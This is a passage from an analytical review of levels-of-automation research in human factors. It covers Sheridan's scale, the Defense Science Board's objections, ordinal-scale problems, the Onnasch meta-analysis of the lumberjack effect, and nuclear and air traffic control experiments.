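Sheridan defended the original scale by saying that it was never meant to tell designers what to choose, and that defence works here too. An experimenter can still compare one agent with ten at the same level. The criticism applies better to research habits, since the standard experiment has been to raise the level and measure performance, workload and situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning make a stronger argument when they consider using a separate scale for each stage or each system. They argue that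 such descriptions would be more accurate but would tend towards describing one case at a time, and designers would lose the general predictions that made levels attractive.

### The Defense Science Board's advice

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, had already raised a more practical version of these objections in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Department of Defense had paid for, and advised the department to abandon the idea. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the task force's retired officers, technologists and academics were unanimous.

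The task force thought the levels drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. It also thought the levels implied that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, whereas a drone may perform several tasks at once, each divided differently between person and machine. Worse, planners had used the levels as roadmaps, treating each one as the next milestone. The task force blamed this practice for brittle designs that needed extra staff to fill the gaps and adapted poorly to new missions.

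Much of this criticism concerns the misuse of levels. The task force described Sheridan's scale as a vocabulary for the state of an interaction at a given moment, and said that people often misread it as a ladder of increasing difficulty. Its advice is therefore a stronger argument against using levels to plan than against using them to describe a function. The task force also drew on work by Woods, so its advice is not fully independent of the academic critics.

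The Defense Science Board proposed replacing levels with three ways of looking at a design. The first is by the user's position, from the operator of a single vehicle to the mission commander. The second is by phase of the mission, since a drone might need different help at take-off, in flight and on landing. The third is by the trade-offs that more automation brings to the whole system. For instance, software that finds the best plan for expected conditions may handle unexpected ones badly. New capacity also creates new demand. Planners had expected about 20 continuous drone patrols, but commanders came to want 85, and it was not unusual for 170 people to support a single patrol.

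This framework still addresses the question of who does what. Its first stated aim is to make the allocation of mental work between human and computer explicit, with that allocation to be specified at each rank and in each phase. In this respect it is closer to Miller's task-by-task delegation than to Dekker and Woods.

*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing on the department's research plans, repeated the recommendation to adopt the framework. But military designers continued to use levels, and van Tuijn and colleagues were still using an eight-level scale for their naval boats in 2026.

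### Whether the alternatives predict better

Critics fault levels for weak prediction, so it is reasonable to ask how well their alternatives predict. Interdependence analysis has the most impressive result. Using this method, Johnson's team won the Virtual Robotics Challenge in a field of 26, scoring 52 of a possible 60 points to the runner-up's 39. But the teams differed in many ways besides their design method, and Johnson's had also worked hard to make its robot walk reliably. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have devised the same tools without the method.

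The hose task is also weaker evidence than it seems. The table included the warning that the robot could not check its own grasp, but the team automated the grasp anyway and changed the design only after what it calls "many frustrating failures". The table explained the failures well, but explaining failures is easier than predicting them.

The other proposals are further from being tested. The Defense Science Board called its framework a starting point for others to refine. Dekker and Woods offer a question, and Lee offers a wider view of what to include. Jamieson and Skraaning warn against replacing levels with any other single idea, such as trust or teamwork, because that would narrow designers' choices again.

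Seppelt and colleagues tested alternatives to SAE's six levels, but for explaining cars to the public, not for predicting performance. They surveyed people on the levels and on several sets of plainer terms. The plainer terms had mixed results, and with both schemes people were best at telling the extremes apart. The team then proposed just two categories, "driving" and "riding", according to whether the car needs a driver. These categories are still a two-level scale of who does what, although the proposal follows a long argument against dividing up the driver's job.

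A fair test would compare two versions of a system for which the approaches lead to different predictions. Both versions could have the same level of automation, but only one would show the operator the next action in time to stop it. Researchers using the degree of automation would have no reason to expect a difference, while those using an interdependence table would expect operators to catch more errors with the version that shows the action. Researchers would have to record both predictions before anyone used the system. Neither Johnson and colleagues nor the Defense Science Board reports such a comparison.

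## Whether the levels and the combined ordering form an ordinal scale

Predictions about "more automation" need a way to tell which of two systems is more automated. An ordinal scale should do this for any two systems, and researchers usually treat both the ten levels and the degree of automation as ordinal scales. The ten levels come close to being one if they describe a single decision. The degree of automation is only a partial order because it leaves many pairs of systems unranked, but it works as an ordinal scale within a set of systems chosen so that every pair can be ranked.

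### What increases from level 1 to level 10

The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch's group describes the levels as a continuum of both how much autonomy and responsibility the automation has and how much physical and mental work the person still does. If the automation's autonomy and responsibility rose and the person's work fell at every step, the order of the levels would be beyond dispute. The table shows what the 2000 wording of the scale specifies at each level.

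| Level | Options the person sees | If the person does nothing | What the person hears afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing happens | Not specified |
| 2 | All | Nothing happens | Not specified |
| 3 | A few | Nothing happens | Not specified |
| 4 | One | Nothing happens | Not specified |
| 5 | One | Nothing happens | Not specified |
| 6 | One | The computer acts after a delay | Not specified |
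| 7 | Not specified | The computer acts | Always a report |
| 8 | Not specified | The computer acts | A report on request |
| 9 | Not specified | The computer acts | A report if the computer decides to give one |
| 10 | Not specified | The computer acts | The computer ignores the person |

Only the third column covers all ten levels, and it has three different entries, so on its own it would produce a three-level scale. The other distinctions come from the options offered, who carries out the action, and the reports.

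Some steps therefore change one side of the continuum but not the other. From level 4 to level 5, the person no longer has to carry out the action but still decides whether it happens. From level 5 to level 6, the computer does the same work as before but now goes ahead unless the person objects. From level 7 to level 8, the computer does slightly less, since it no longer sends unrequested reports, and the person does slightly more, since they have to ask for one. Level 8 is therefore below level 7 when measured by work, and it ranks higher only because the person will probably know less.

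Johnson and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, call the levels "neither ordinal nor representative of value". They point out that the 1978 table mixes the task (finding options, selecting one and starting the action) with the teamwork around it (requesting options, approving an action and reporting back). They think whether starting an action should count for more than reporting one probably depends on what the machine starts and reports. A report that an aircraft has left its assigned altitude may matter far more than an automatic handoff.

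### Two doubtful pairs of neighbours

Level 4 is sure to belong above level 3 only if the level 4 tool hides the alternatives to the option it suggests, and the scale does not specify whether it does. Suggesting one option requires more selection than suggesting a few, but Johnson and colleagues note that whoever filters the options has power over a person with no other way to learn what they are. Suppose there are twelve ways to separate two aircraft. One tool shows the controller three and hides nine, which is level 3. Another lists all twelve and recommends one, which is level 4 if the recommendation is what counts. The level 3 tool has more influence over the decision.

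From level 8 to level 9, the choice of whether the person hears about an action passes from the person to the computer. This increases the computer's control, but the person does not necessarily know less. Suppose each of two tools sends forty instructions during a shift. A busy controller with the level 8 tool asks about five of them, while the level 9 tool reports thirty, so the controller with the more automated tool is better informed. Level 7 also fits awkwardly here, because a fixed rule determines reporting and neither the person nor the computer has a choice. If control over reporting were the only criterion, level 7 would belong between levels 8 and 9.

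The ten levels may still have an order despite these difficulties. Hotel stars combine room size, service and other features, but they still rank hotels because inspectors have a rule for combining them. The ten levels have a similar, implicit rule. A computer that can act without the person ranks above one that can't. Computers that can't rank higher the fewer options they offer, and computers that can rank higher the less they report.

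The rule gives the chance to stop an action absolute priority over information about it, which is questionable. Johnson and colleagues say that a footnote to Sheridan and Verplank's original table allowed for other combinations, and they use one in which the computer leaves plenty of time for a veto, as at level 6, but reports only on request, as at level 8. An ordinary level 7 tool acts at once and always reports. The combined version gives more control to a controller who watches every proposal, but one who is too busy to watch may find out what happened only if using the level 7 tool. The scale ranks level 7 higher for both controllers.

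The scale also has a narrower scope than many of its users assume. Johnson and colleagues point out that the title of the 1978 table restricts it to "a single elemental decisive step". Level 10 therefore means full automation of that step, and almost any machine reaches it if the step is small enough. For example, some cars in DARPA's Urban Challenge failed to drive the set course by themselves, as they were meant to, but could follow a road without traffic. They were partly automatic at the first task and fully automatic at the second. The levels can rank two ways of handling the same decision, but they can't show that a car at level 7 for one task is more automated than a drone at level 5 for another.

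### Counting the pairs that have no order

The degree of automation has to rank systems by their levels at all four stages. A system's levels can be written as a profile (a1, a2, a3, a4), running from information acquisition to action implementation. The safest way to compare two systems is stage by stage, so that system B is at least as automated as system A when B's level at each stage is at least as high as A's.

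This *stage-by-stage rule* ranks a tool with the profile (2, 2, 1, 0) as more automated than one with (2, 1, 1, 0). But it does not rank (2, 1, 0, 0) against (1, 1, 1, 0), because the first tool does more to acquire information and the second does more to select an action.

This report's own calculation uses the grid from an illustration in the 2014 meta-analysis, which has three levels at each stage: manual (0), low (1) and high (2). The four stages give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible profiles, which form 81 × 80 / 2 = 3,240 pairs.

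At any one stage, the levels of A and B can combine in nine ways, and B's level is at least as high as A's in six of them. Across four stages, this gives 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 combinations in which B is at least as automated as A at every stage. In 81 of these, A and B have the same profile. The rule therefore ranks 1,215 of the 3,240 pairs of different profiles and leaves 2,025 (62.5%) unranked.

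Onnasch's group would rank many of those pairs, because its second postulate counts a later stage as more automation. Under a *later-stage rule* based on this postulate, moving one level from an earlier stage to a later one also makes a system more automated. Adding a system's levels from the last stage backwards gives four sums: a4, a3 + a4, a2 + a3 + a4, and a1 + a2 + a3 + a4. With the rule included, B is at least as automated as A when none of B's sums is lower than the matching sum for A.

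A diagnostic tool with a low level of analysis, (0, 1, 0, 0), has the sums 0, 0, 1 and 1. A treatment adviser with a low level of decision automation, (0, 0, 1, 0), has the sums 0, 1, 1 and 1, so it ranks higher. An excellent diagnostic tool, (0, 2, 0, 0), has the sums 0, 0, 2 and 2. Its last two sums are higher than the adviser's but its second is lower, so the rule doesn't rank the two. The rule gives the same answers as Onnasch's group in all four of its cases.

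The pairs that the later-stage rule ranks can be counted by subtracting A's level from B's at each stage. A difference of 0 can arise in three ways, differences of 1 and −1 in two ways each, and differences of 2 and −2 in one way each. The differences are added up from the last stage backwards, and any combination whose running total falls below zero is dropped. This leaves six combinations after one stage, 43 after two, 331 after three and 2,645 after four. After the 81 pairs of identical profiles are removed, the rule ranks 2,564 pairs and leaves 676, or 20.9%, unranked.

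The improvement depends on the strong assumption that any step at a later stage counts for at least as much as any step at an earlier stage, because the later-stage rule exchanges levels one for one. Suppose one tool hides aircraft that it classifies as irrelevant, with the profile (2, 0, 0, 0). A second tool only highlights the relevant aircraft, but it also lets the controller send an instruction by key press instead of by voice, with the profile (1, 0, 0, 1). The rule ranks the second tool higher, although hiding aircraft may replace much more of the controller's work than the key press does. Ranking the levels within each stage does not show how steps at different stages compare.

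Both percentages also treat all 81 profiles as equally common, which they are not. A few may be impossible to build, since high automation of a decision usually includes carrying it out. A system can automate a late stage without the earlier ones. In the meta-analysis's example, a doctor's own diagnosis could trigger an automated choice of treatment. But designers more often automate later stages in addition to earlier ones.

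If no stage has a higher level than the stage before it, only 15 profiles remain, such as (2, 2, 1, 0), and far fewer pairs of profiles lack an order.

| Systems compared | Pairs | Unranked by the stage-by-stage rule | Unranked by the later-stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 81 profiles | 3,240 | 2,025 (62.5%) | 676 (20.9%) |
| The 15 profiles that never rise from one stage to the next | 105 | 15 (14.3%) | 4 (3.8%) |

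Unranked pairs are therefore rare among systems that designers build up one stage at a time, but more common where users can switch functions on and off separately. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report on airline flight decks, in which operators who had arranged automation in a simple hierarchy concluded that it "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently. The stage-by-stage rule does not rank steering by hand with the automatic throttle on against using the autopilot and setting the thrust by hand. Jamieson and Skraaning report similar trouble in process plants, where protections, controllers and scripts work together, and call assigning such combinations to ordinal levels "speculative".

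### The defence, and an exception in the 18 experiments

Onnasch's group has a good answer to much of this, since it declines to rank confounds and reports none in its 18 experiments. If every pair of versions within an experiment can be ranked, those versions form an ordinal scale. A partial order can contain many such sets, and the group compares ranks only within an experiment.

The claim about the 18 experiments needs a small qualification, because one of them tested the ten levels of Endsley and Kaber. Scoring each of that scale's four roles as 0 for the person, 1 for both and 2 for the computer gives another grid of 81 profiles, so the same rules apply. The stage-by-stage rule ranks 42 of the 45 pairs of levels. The three exceptions are all neighbours:

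- batch processing (level 3) and shared control (level 4)
- blended decision making (level 6) and the rigid system (level 7)
- the rigid system (level 7) and automated decision making (level 8)

In the rigid system, for example, the computer does more of the generating and less of the selecting than in blended decision making. The later-stage rule ranks all three pairs but reverses the published order of two, putting batch processing above shared control and blended decision making above the rigid system.

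Someone could object that generating and selecting options both belong to the decision stage, so the last two pairs differ only within one stage. Batch processing and shared control would still be a problem, because shared control gives more help with the decision while batch processing automates more of the action.

This shows that the numbers on a published scale can settle a comparison that the postulates leave open, but it hardly affects the results of the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis measures agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. With ten levels and no ties, reversing one pair changes tau by 2/45, or about 0.04.

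### What follows from a ranking, and what doesn't

The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order, so relabelling levels 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2 and 10 loses no information. A conclusion about automation drawn from such a scale is therefore sound only if it holds under every relabelling that keeps the order.

If the levels are only ordinal, comparing averages is unreliable, because renumbering the levels in the same order can reverse the result. Suppose one system has two functions at levels 3 and 9, and another has both functions at level 7. The averages are 6 and 7, so the second system appears more automated. If levels 9 and 10 were renumbered 20 and 21, the order would stay the same, but the first system would average 11.5 and appear more automated. Calling a system at level 8 "twice as automated" as one at level 4 is also unjustified, since that ratio depends on how Sheridan and Verplank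 numbered their list.

Slopes are also invalid on an ordinal scale, because they depend on the numbers chosen as labels. Suppose operators need 10, 12 and 14 seconds to recover from failures of three increasingly automated tools. If the tools are labelled 1, 2 and 3, each level appears to add two seconds. If the third tool is labelled 10 instead, each unit between the second and third tools appears to add only a quarter of a second. The finding that recovery time rises with each tool is legitimate because it doesn't depend on the labels.

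Onnasch's group mostly respected these limits. It chose Kendall's tau because tau uses only the order of the ranks and does not assume they are equally spaced. The group then averaged the taus from different experiments, which is also acceptable in this respect because a tau measures how well two rankings agree, not a level of automation. The group acknowledged that ranks could not show whether the trade-off between routine and failure performance was linear. It called for "psychophysical" research, which measures how strongly people perceive something, before anyone constructs a finer scale.

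A ranking is still enough for a designer who wants to find the last version before recovery time jumps, because renumbering the versions in the same order would not change which one that is.

The group's proposed boundary between analysing information and selecting actions is harder to interpret. Failures did more damage in experiments that compared versions of the automation on either side of it. Something about selecting actions may be especially important, as the group suggests, or those versions may have differed more in how much work the automation did. It isn't possible to tell which from ranks alone, because they don't show how large the step between two versions is. Either explanation supports similar practical advice, which is to be careful at the boundary.

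Critics of levels can also inadvertently assume equal distances between them. Jamieson and Skraaning tested four levels of automated procedures with licensed nuclear operators and found that situation awareness improved with more automation. They used a linear contrast, a test for a straight-line trend that normally gives four levels the evenly spaced weights −3, −1, 1 and 3, and reported a large effect (partial eta squared of 0.30). This is reasonable evidence of an upward trend, but the reported effect size depends partly on the spacing, and the test does not show that each level added the same amount.

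A correct ranking of levels of automation would not guarantee that performance follows the same order. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that people performed worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Sharing the task clearly falls between the other two arrangements in how much work the computer does. The result therefore counts against using the order to predict performance, but it does not show that the order is wrong.

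### Asking people to rank automation

Most of these rankings rest on the judgement of the researchers who use them. In the 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch assigned the ranks and two co-authors, Wickens and Manzey, checked them. All three had already helped to develop the concept of degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning mention doubts about whether this ranking method supports conclusions about performance, but do not elaborate. Using raters without a stake in the theory would at least show whether they arrive at the same order.

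The nearest existing evidence seems to be the survey by Seppelt and colleagues, in which members of the public were best at telling the extremes of driving automation apart. That is consistent with an order that is clear at the ends but doubtful in the middle. But the survey tested how well people understood the names and descriptions, not how well they could judge which system is more automated.

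A direct study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show experienced controllers tools at the ten levels, in all 45 possible pairs, and ask which tool in each pair is more automated. If the controllers agreed on nearly every pair, the scale would have a shared order even though it mixes several attributes. If many of them ranked tool A above B, B above C and C above A, no ordinal scale could represent their judgements.

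Researchers might also be able to estimate the distances between levels from how often raters disagree. If raters split evenly over whether level 8 or 9 is more automated but all agree on the order of levels 5 and 6, they probably see 8 and 9 as closer together. Psychologists have long used such comparisons to build interval scales, though only with further assumptions about how judgements vary. The resulting scale would measure how automated the tools seem to controllers, and researchers would still have to test whether that predicts how controllers cope when a tool fails.

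## Whether a higher degree of automation predicts performance

The lumberjack effect is named after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. Besides the trade-off between routine and failure performance, it predicts that workload falls as the degree of automation rises, because the machine does more of the work. It also predicts that situation awareness falls, because people turn their attention to other things.

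Early experiments gave mixed support for the predicted trade-off. Sarter and Schroeder's comparison of two icing aids for pilots fitted the prediction, but other experiments found no trade-off. In one of these, by Endsley and Kiris, medium levels of automation were best for situation awareness and for taking over manually. Most of the experiments were too small to settle the question alone, so Onnasch's group pooled 18 of them in its 2014 meta-analysis.

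### How the meta-analysis worked

Each experiment had to compare at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. A meta-analysis normally averages effect sizes, but few of these experiments reported them. The group instead ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by results, then compared the two rankings. Differences in results that were not statistically significant counted as ties.

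The group also had to sort very different measures into a few categories. Routine performance meant fault-finding time in one experiment and decision accuracy in another. Return-to-manual performance covered only complete breakdowns, after which people did the task by hand. If the automation kept running but gave wrong advice, the group counted a person's failure to notice as a sign of poor situation awareness.

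Kendall's tau then measured how well the two rankings agreed. Suppose controllers work manually (rank 0), with a highlighting tool (rank 1) and with a resolving tool (rank 2). These three conditions form three pairs. If performance improves at each step, the rankings agree on all three pairs and tau is 1. If controllers do best with the highlighting tool and worst manually, the rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

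If the two tools tie, the rankings agree on two of the three pairs, and the tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement. The published figures fit a version of tau that allows for ties. It divides the 2 agreements by the square root of 3 × 2, where 3 is the number of pairs and 2 is the number without a tie, which gives 0.82.

In this last case, tau is high even though the resolving tool is no better than the highlighting tool, because both are better than no tool. This is a weakness in the method, since a high tau can reflect the difference between some automation and none, which few people dispute, rather than the difference between more and less. The problem arises in a real experiment by Manzey and colleagues, whose routine tau of 0.91 is possible only if the group without an aid is counted as a fourth condition alongside the three aids.

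### What the 18 experiments showed

The group averaged the taus for each measure, counting every experiment equally, and tested whether the average differed from zero in the expected direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Negative, near zero, positive | Average tau | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 1, 3, 12 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | 5, 3, 1 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
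| Situation awareness | 11 | 5, 4, 2 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | 6, 4, 2 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

The routine benefit is the best-supported result, because 12 of the 16 experiments show it and the average is far from zero. It is also the least surprising, since few organizations would install automation that made ordinary work worse.

The result for return-to-manual performance matters more to a designer but comes from about half as many experiments. It is significant on a one-tailed test, which can detect only an effect in the predicted direction. Such a test is defensible when a theory predicts a direction, but a two-tailed test would give a p of about 0.06.

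The result for situation awareness is borderline even on the one-tailed test. The published p for workload seems to be wrong, because the reported t statistic of −1.28 from 12 experiments corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.11. In two experiments, people reported considerably higher workload with more automation.

The method could also have hidden real effects, because a small experiment often finds no significant difference even when one exists. Onnasch and her co-authors recorded such results as ties, and they acknowledged that they might have underestimated the trends for this reason. The averages could therefore overstate or understate the trends, and they don't measure how many seconds or errors an extra degree of automation adds.

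The group nevertheless concluded that its results "fairly conclusively confirm" the lumberjack effect. It also rejected the idea that medium levels are best, because it saw no degree below which automation brings benefits without costs. The data do not quite support this reasoning, because a negative average tau shows only that failure performance tends to fall somewhere along the range. Performance could stay level over several steps and then drop, as it does in the group's own sketch of the trade-off.

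### The supposed boundary at action selection

The group's most practical claim was that the drawbacks of automation increase when it moves from analysing information to selecting actions. Six of the 18 experiments compared versions on either side of this boundary. Their average tau for routine performance was +0.68, somewhat above the overall figure. For return-to-manual performance it was −0.90, against −0.34 overall. This looks like very strong evidence that the boundary matters.

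But only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and the −0.90 is the average of their taus. The life-support experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch had a tau of −0.82, and a 2011 experiment by the same three researchers had a tau of −1. Two results from one research team justify investigating the boundary but don't establish it.

The two experiments also strongly influence the overall result. The other seven taus for return-to-manual performance average about −0.17, which is not significantly different from zero (one-tailed p of about 0.14). The general claim about failures and the claim about the boundary therefore share much of their evidence. This does not show that the effect is absent, since leaving out two of the three strongest results would weaken almost any average.

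In the life-support experiment, the drop came at a different point. The second aid listed the actions to take, so it had crossed the boundary, but only the students whose aid had also carried out the actions controlled the oxygen worse afterwards than at the start. If there is a threshold in these data, it lies between recommending actions and performing them.

A designer could still reasonably be wary of automating decisions, since a person who no longer chooses actions may lose track of why the system acts as it does. However, the −0.90 adds little evidence for that argument.

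### Experiments with professionals

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and most had trained only by practising the experimental task. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (catlab, 2026) nevertheless describes the lumberjack effect as established exclusively in trained operators. Onnasch's group reported that experience made no difference to the trade-off, but they could hardly test this, because only one experiment with experts had a value for return-to-manual performance.

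In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning separately listed the four experiments whose participants were not students. The taus for routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, showing no consistent benefit. Only Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with air traffic controllers had a tau for return-to-manual performance, and it was 0.

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there was little evidence for the predictions in complex workplaces. That is fair, but the list isn't good evidence against the predictions either. The −0.82 comes from military personnel doing a task outside their expertise. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots did badly when the more automated icing aid was wrong. Onnasch's group cites that study as an example of the trade-off, but the group's table gives only the pilots' routine performance, and the list also omits how they did when the aid was wrong.

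The zeros are also hard to interpret. Endsley later pointed out that one of these experiments had six participants and another had three in each condition. With so few people, only very large differences would be significant, and smaller ones were counted as ties. Endsley also cites a significant benefit (p = 0.01) for Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers when their aid worked normally, although the meta-analysis gives that experiment a routine tau of 0. The group merged the rankings when an experiment had several measures, which may explain the discrepancy.

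Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) present further evidence from nuclear power in their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In a 2002 simulator experiment, people carried out plant procedures with different amounts of computer help. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, but the degree of automation had no effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload.

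This is half of the lumberjack effect, the benefit without the harm. But according to the slides, most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. Another possible explanation in the slides is that all the versions were below the point where the harm begins to increase. That would preserve the theory but make it less useful, because unless researchers can locate the point in advance, a flat result fits the theory as well as a falling one.

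### The nuclear simulator experiment

A second experiment, also from 2002, became the main test. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Each crew used four degrees of automation: a manual version of the procedures and three versions in which a computer did progressively more.

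Each scenario began with a test of the system that relieves excess pressure in the plant. Over about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves, small valves that control the larger relief valves. One pilot valve failed, which left a relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue because the plant was not in the state the next step required. The right response was to close the block valve, a second valve on the same line.

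The same fault then recurred under more demanding conditions. A disturbance such as a leak brought the relief system into use, and the crew had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant. Later, the reactor shut down automatically and the stuck valve caused problems again. The four scenarios differed in which valve stuck and what caused the disturbance.

The crews' measured situation awareness improved as automation increased, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that they would know less about the plant and handle the fault worse. The degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. But the operators felt that they cooperated less well with the more automated versions and were more out of the loop. The degree of automation explained a larger share of the variation in their ratings of cooperation (0.41) than in their situation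 awareness (0.30).

Awareness improved, performance stayed the same, and the operators' opinions got worse, so a designer who had relied on the degree of automation to predict all three would have been wrong about at least one.

### The objections and the replies

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Their first objection was that the valve had failed, rather than the computerized procedure. They wanted the aid itself to disappear or make a mistake, such as suggesting a wrong step.

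The case is less clear-cut than that because the procedure, though it had not given bad advice, had stopped, and the crew had to find the solution without it. For an operator, this is close to an automation failure. Endsley, who supports the lumberjack effect, sided with Jamieson and Skraaning on this point.

Their earlier table complicates their position, however. In 2018 they entered a zero for this experiment under routine performance and left return-to-manual performance blank, but in the 2020 article they reported failure performance and wrote that the experiment had no routine measure. This change suggests that the categories do not fit the event well. The experiment also cannot show a trade-off between routine and failure performance, because it measured only failure performance.

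Wickens and colleagues' objection to the measure of situation awareness is stronger. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers scored whether these ratings agreed with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The measure may partly reflect general knowledge of the plant, and by the time the operators gave their ratings, they may have worked out what had happened.

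Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no measure of situation awareness is well validated for process control, and that stopping a realistic simulation to ask questions would disrupt the work. They also thought their critics were applying a double standard, since the 2014 meta-analysis had accepted indirect measures, such as failing to notice bad advice. These replies are reasonable, but this measure is still not a good indicator of what a crew knew when the valve stuck. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that more automation helps awareness, and somewhat better evidence that it did no obvious harm.

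The third dispute was about statistical power, the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if it exists. Wickens and colleagues doubted that eight crews were enough. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series. The effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70), with a calculated power of 0.94. This makes a large effect in these scenarios unlikely, but whether it also rules out a small one depends on the effect size they assumed in the calculation.

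Wickens and colleagues also thought the operators' ratings deserved more weight, because the questions addressed the out-of-the-loop problem directly. Jamieson and Skraaning responded that unfamiliar technology or a negative attitude to automation could explain the ratings. Shayne Loft, who worked with Griffiths and colleagues on the air traffic experiment, later sided with the operators. Experienced people often know when a busier day or an unexpected event would overload them, even if they manage well in a particular test.

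### A tendency or a law

The argument resumed in 2024, when a journal published 15 commentaries on Skraaning and Jamieson's classification of automation failures. In hers, Endsley defended the lumberjack effect, arguing that the crews would have expected a fault after the first scenario and that having no competing tasks made the out-of-the-loop problem less likely. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the crews had several problems to deal with at once. They added that many crews had not simply learned the answer, because they failed to use the block valve consistently from one scenario to the next.

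Endsley described the effect as probabilistic. More automation makes problems more likely, but training, a clear display or a simple task can prevent them. If so, a few contrary experiments do not refute the effect. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the lumberjack model makes universal predictions, and that its supporters must either confirm these in realistic workplaces or change the model.

Endsley's version is more plausible, since few patterns in human performance hold without exception. But it is less useful to designers, because it makes the degree of automation only one of several influences, and the existing data do not show how much that degree contributes.

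Endsley also pointed to a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. She classed 58% of them as problems of situation awareness or being out of the loop. These cases show that the problem affects professionals outside the laboratory, but showing that it increases with the degree of automation would require knowing how often crews had similar trouble with less automated aircraft. The list also omits all the flights on which automation prevented an accident.

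Loft suggested using Bayes factors to make the null results more informative. Ordinary significance tests can't distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence, but a Bayes factor can, because it compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 10 in favour of no effect would mean that the results were ten times as probable if automation made no difference as they were under the rival hypothesis. A factor near 1 would mean that the results barely favoured either hypothesis. Skraaning and Jamieson found this appealing but worried that the answer would depend on subjective assumptions. Researchers could limit that problem by agreeing beforehand how large an effect the lumberjack model predicts.

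### Results from 2025

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2014 meta-analysis with the experiments published since. The closest recent work is on adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes during use, rather than on degree of automation. Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies and found that adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations compared with fixed automation or manual control, and safety and the handling of failures by about 0.30.

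Johnson suggests that returning work to people at intervals can reduce the drawbacks of high automation. If so, two systems with the same degree of automation could fail differently because one sometimes returns the task to a person. But the comparison group mixes fixed automation with no automation, so the averages do not isolate the benefit of changing the level. They also do not test whether a higher degree of automation makes failures worse.

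Two newer experiments with simulated air traffic control compare degrees of automation directly, with conflicting results. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, students responded more slowly to missed conflicts when they had the resolving tool, which fits the ordering.

In the other experiment, from the same university, 192 people used one or both kinds of tool, and the automation failed only once. People were 42 percentage points more likely to miss the conflict when the highlighting tool failed than when the resolving tool did. This is the reverse of the lumberjack effect, since performance suffered more when the less automated tool failed. The researchers' explanation is that people relied on the highlights to direct their attention, so they overlooked a conflict that wasn't highlighted.

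Having both tools should count as more automation than having the resolving tool alone, because it adds help at an earlier stage, but whether people did better with both depended on which parts failed. When only the resolving part failed, people with both tools noticed the conflict 23.6 seconds sooner than those with the resolving tool alone, and missed it slightly less often. The highlights still marked the conflict that the resolving tool had left unresolved. When both parts failed, people with both tools missed the conflict more often than those with the resolving tool alone, by 15 percentage points.

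## What else changes when experiments raise the degree of automation

Replacing a tool that highlights conflicts with one that resolves them raises the degree of automation, but it also changes what the students see on the screen, gives them less practice at separating aircraft, and exposes them to a different kind of error when the tool is wrong. Any of these changes could affect how they cope with a failure, so two experiments that both raise the degree of automation can easily produce conflicting results.

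### Later stages and more stages

Most experiments that raise the degree of automation add a later stage and also increase the number of automated stages. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots had tracking, monitoring and targeting tasks, and only the targeting task was automated. With partial automation, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. With full automation, the computer also released the weapon.

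Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation, although full automation left them less to do. Releasing the weapon themselves may have kept them alert under partial automation. Or full automation may have slowed them because it automated one more stage, whichever stage that was. In that case, designs like this make automating the last stage look more harmful than it is.

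The bias can also go the other way. In the air traffic experiment with 192 people, highlights helped people notice a conflict that the resolving tool had missed. A later-stage system that keeps such earlier-stage help may fail less badly than the later stage would alone.

Crocoll and Coury's 1990 experiment largely avoided this problem. As Kaber and colleagues summarize it, one group had automated help with acquiring and analysing information, another had help with the decision, and a third had both. When the automation was unreliable, the information group did better than the other two. The number of stages can't explain why the decision group did worse, because it had no more kinds of help than the information group. More surprisingly, the third group also did worse, although it had everything the information group had and a recommendation as well.

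In earlier work, Kaber had switched help with planning and decisions on and off together with help with monitoring and implementation, so nobody could tell which had produced the effects. Kaber and colleagues therefore automated one stage at a time in 2002.

The ten-level experiment by Endsley and Kaber has the same fault when its levels are compared in order. Four of the nine steps from one level to the next change two roles at once, such as the step from blended decision making to the rigid system. But some of the levels form clean comparisons if taken out of order. In the four levels below, the person always selects the option, and the person and computer both monitor.

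| | Both implement | Computer implements |
|---|---|---|
| **Person generates options** | Action support (2) | Batch processing (3) |
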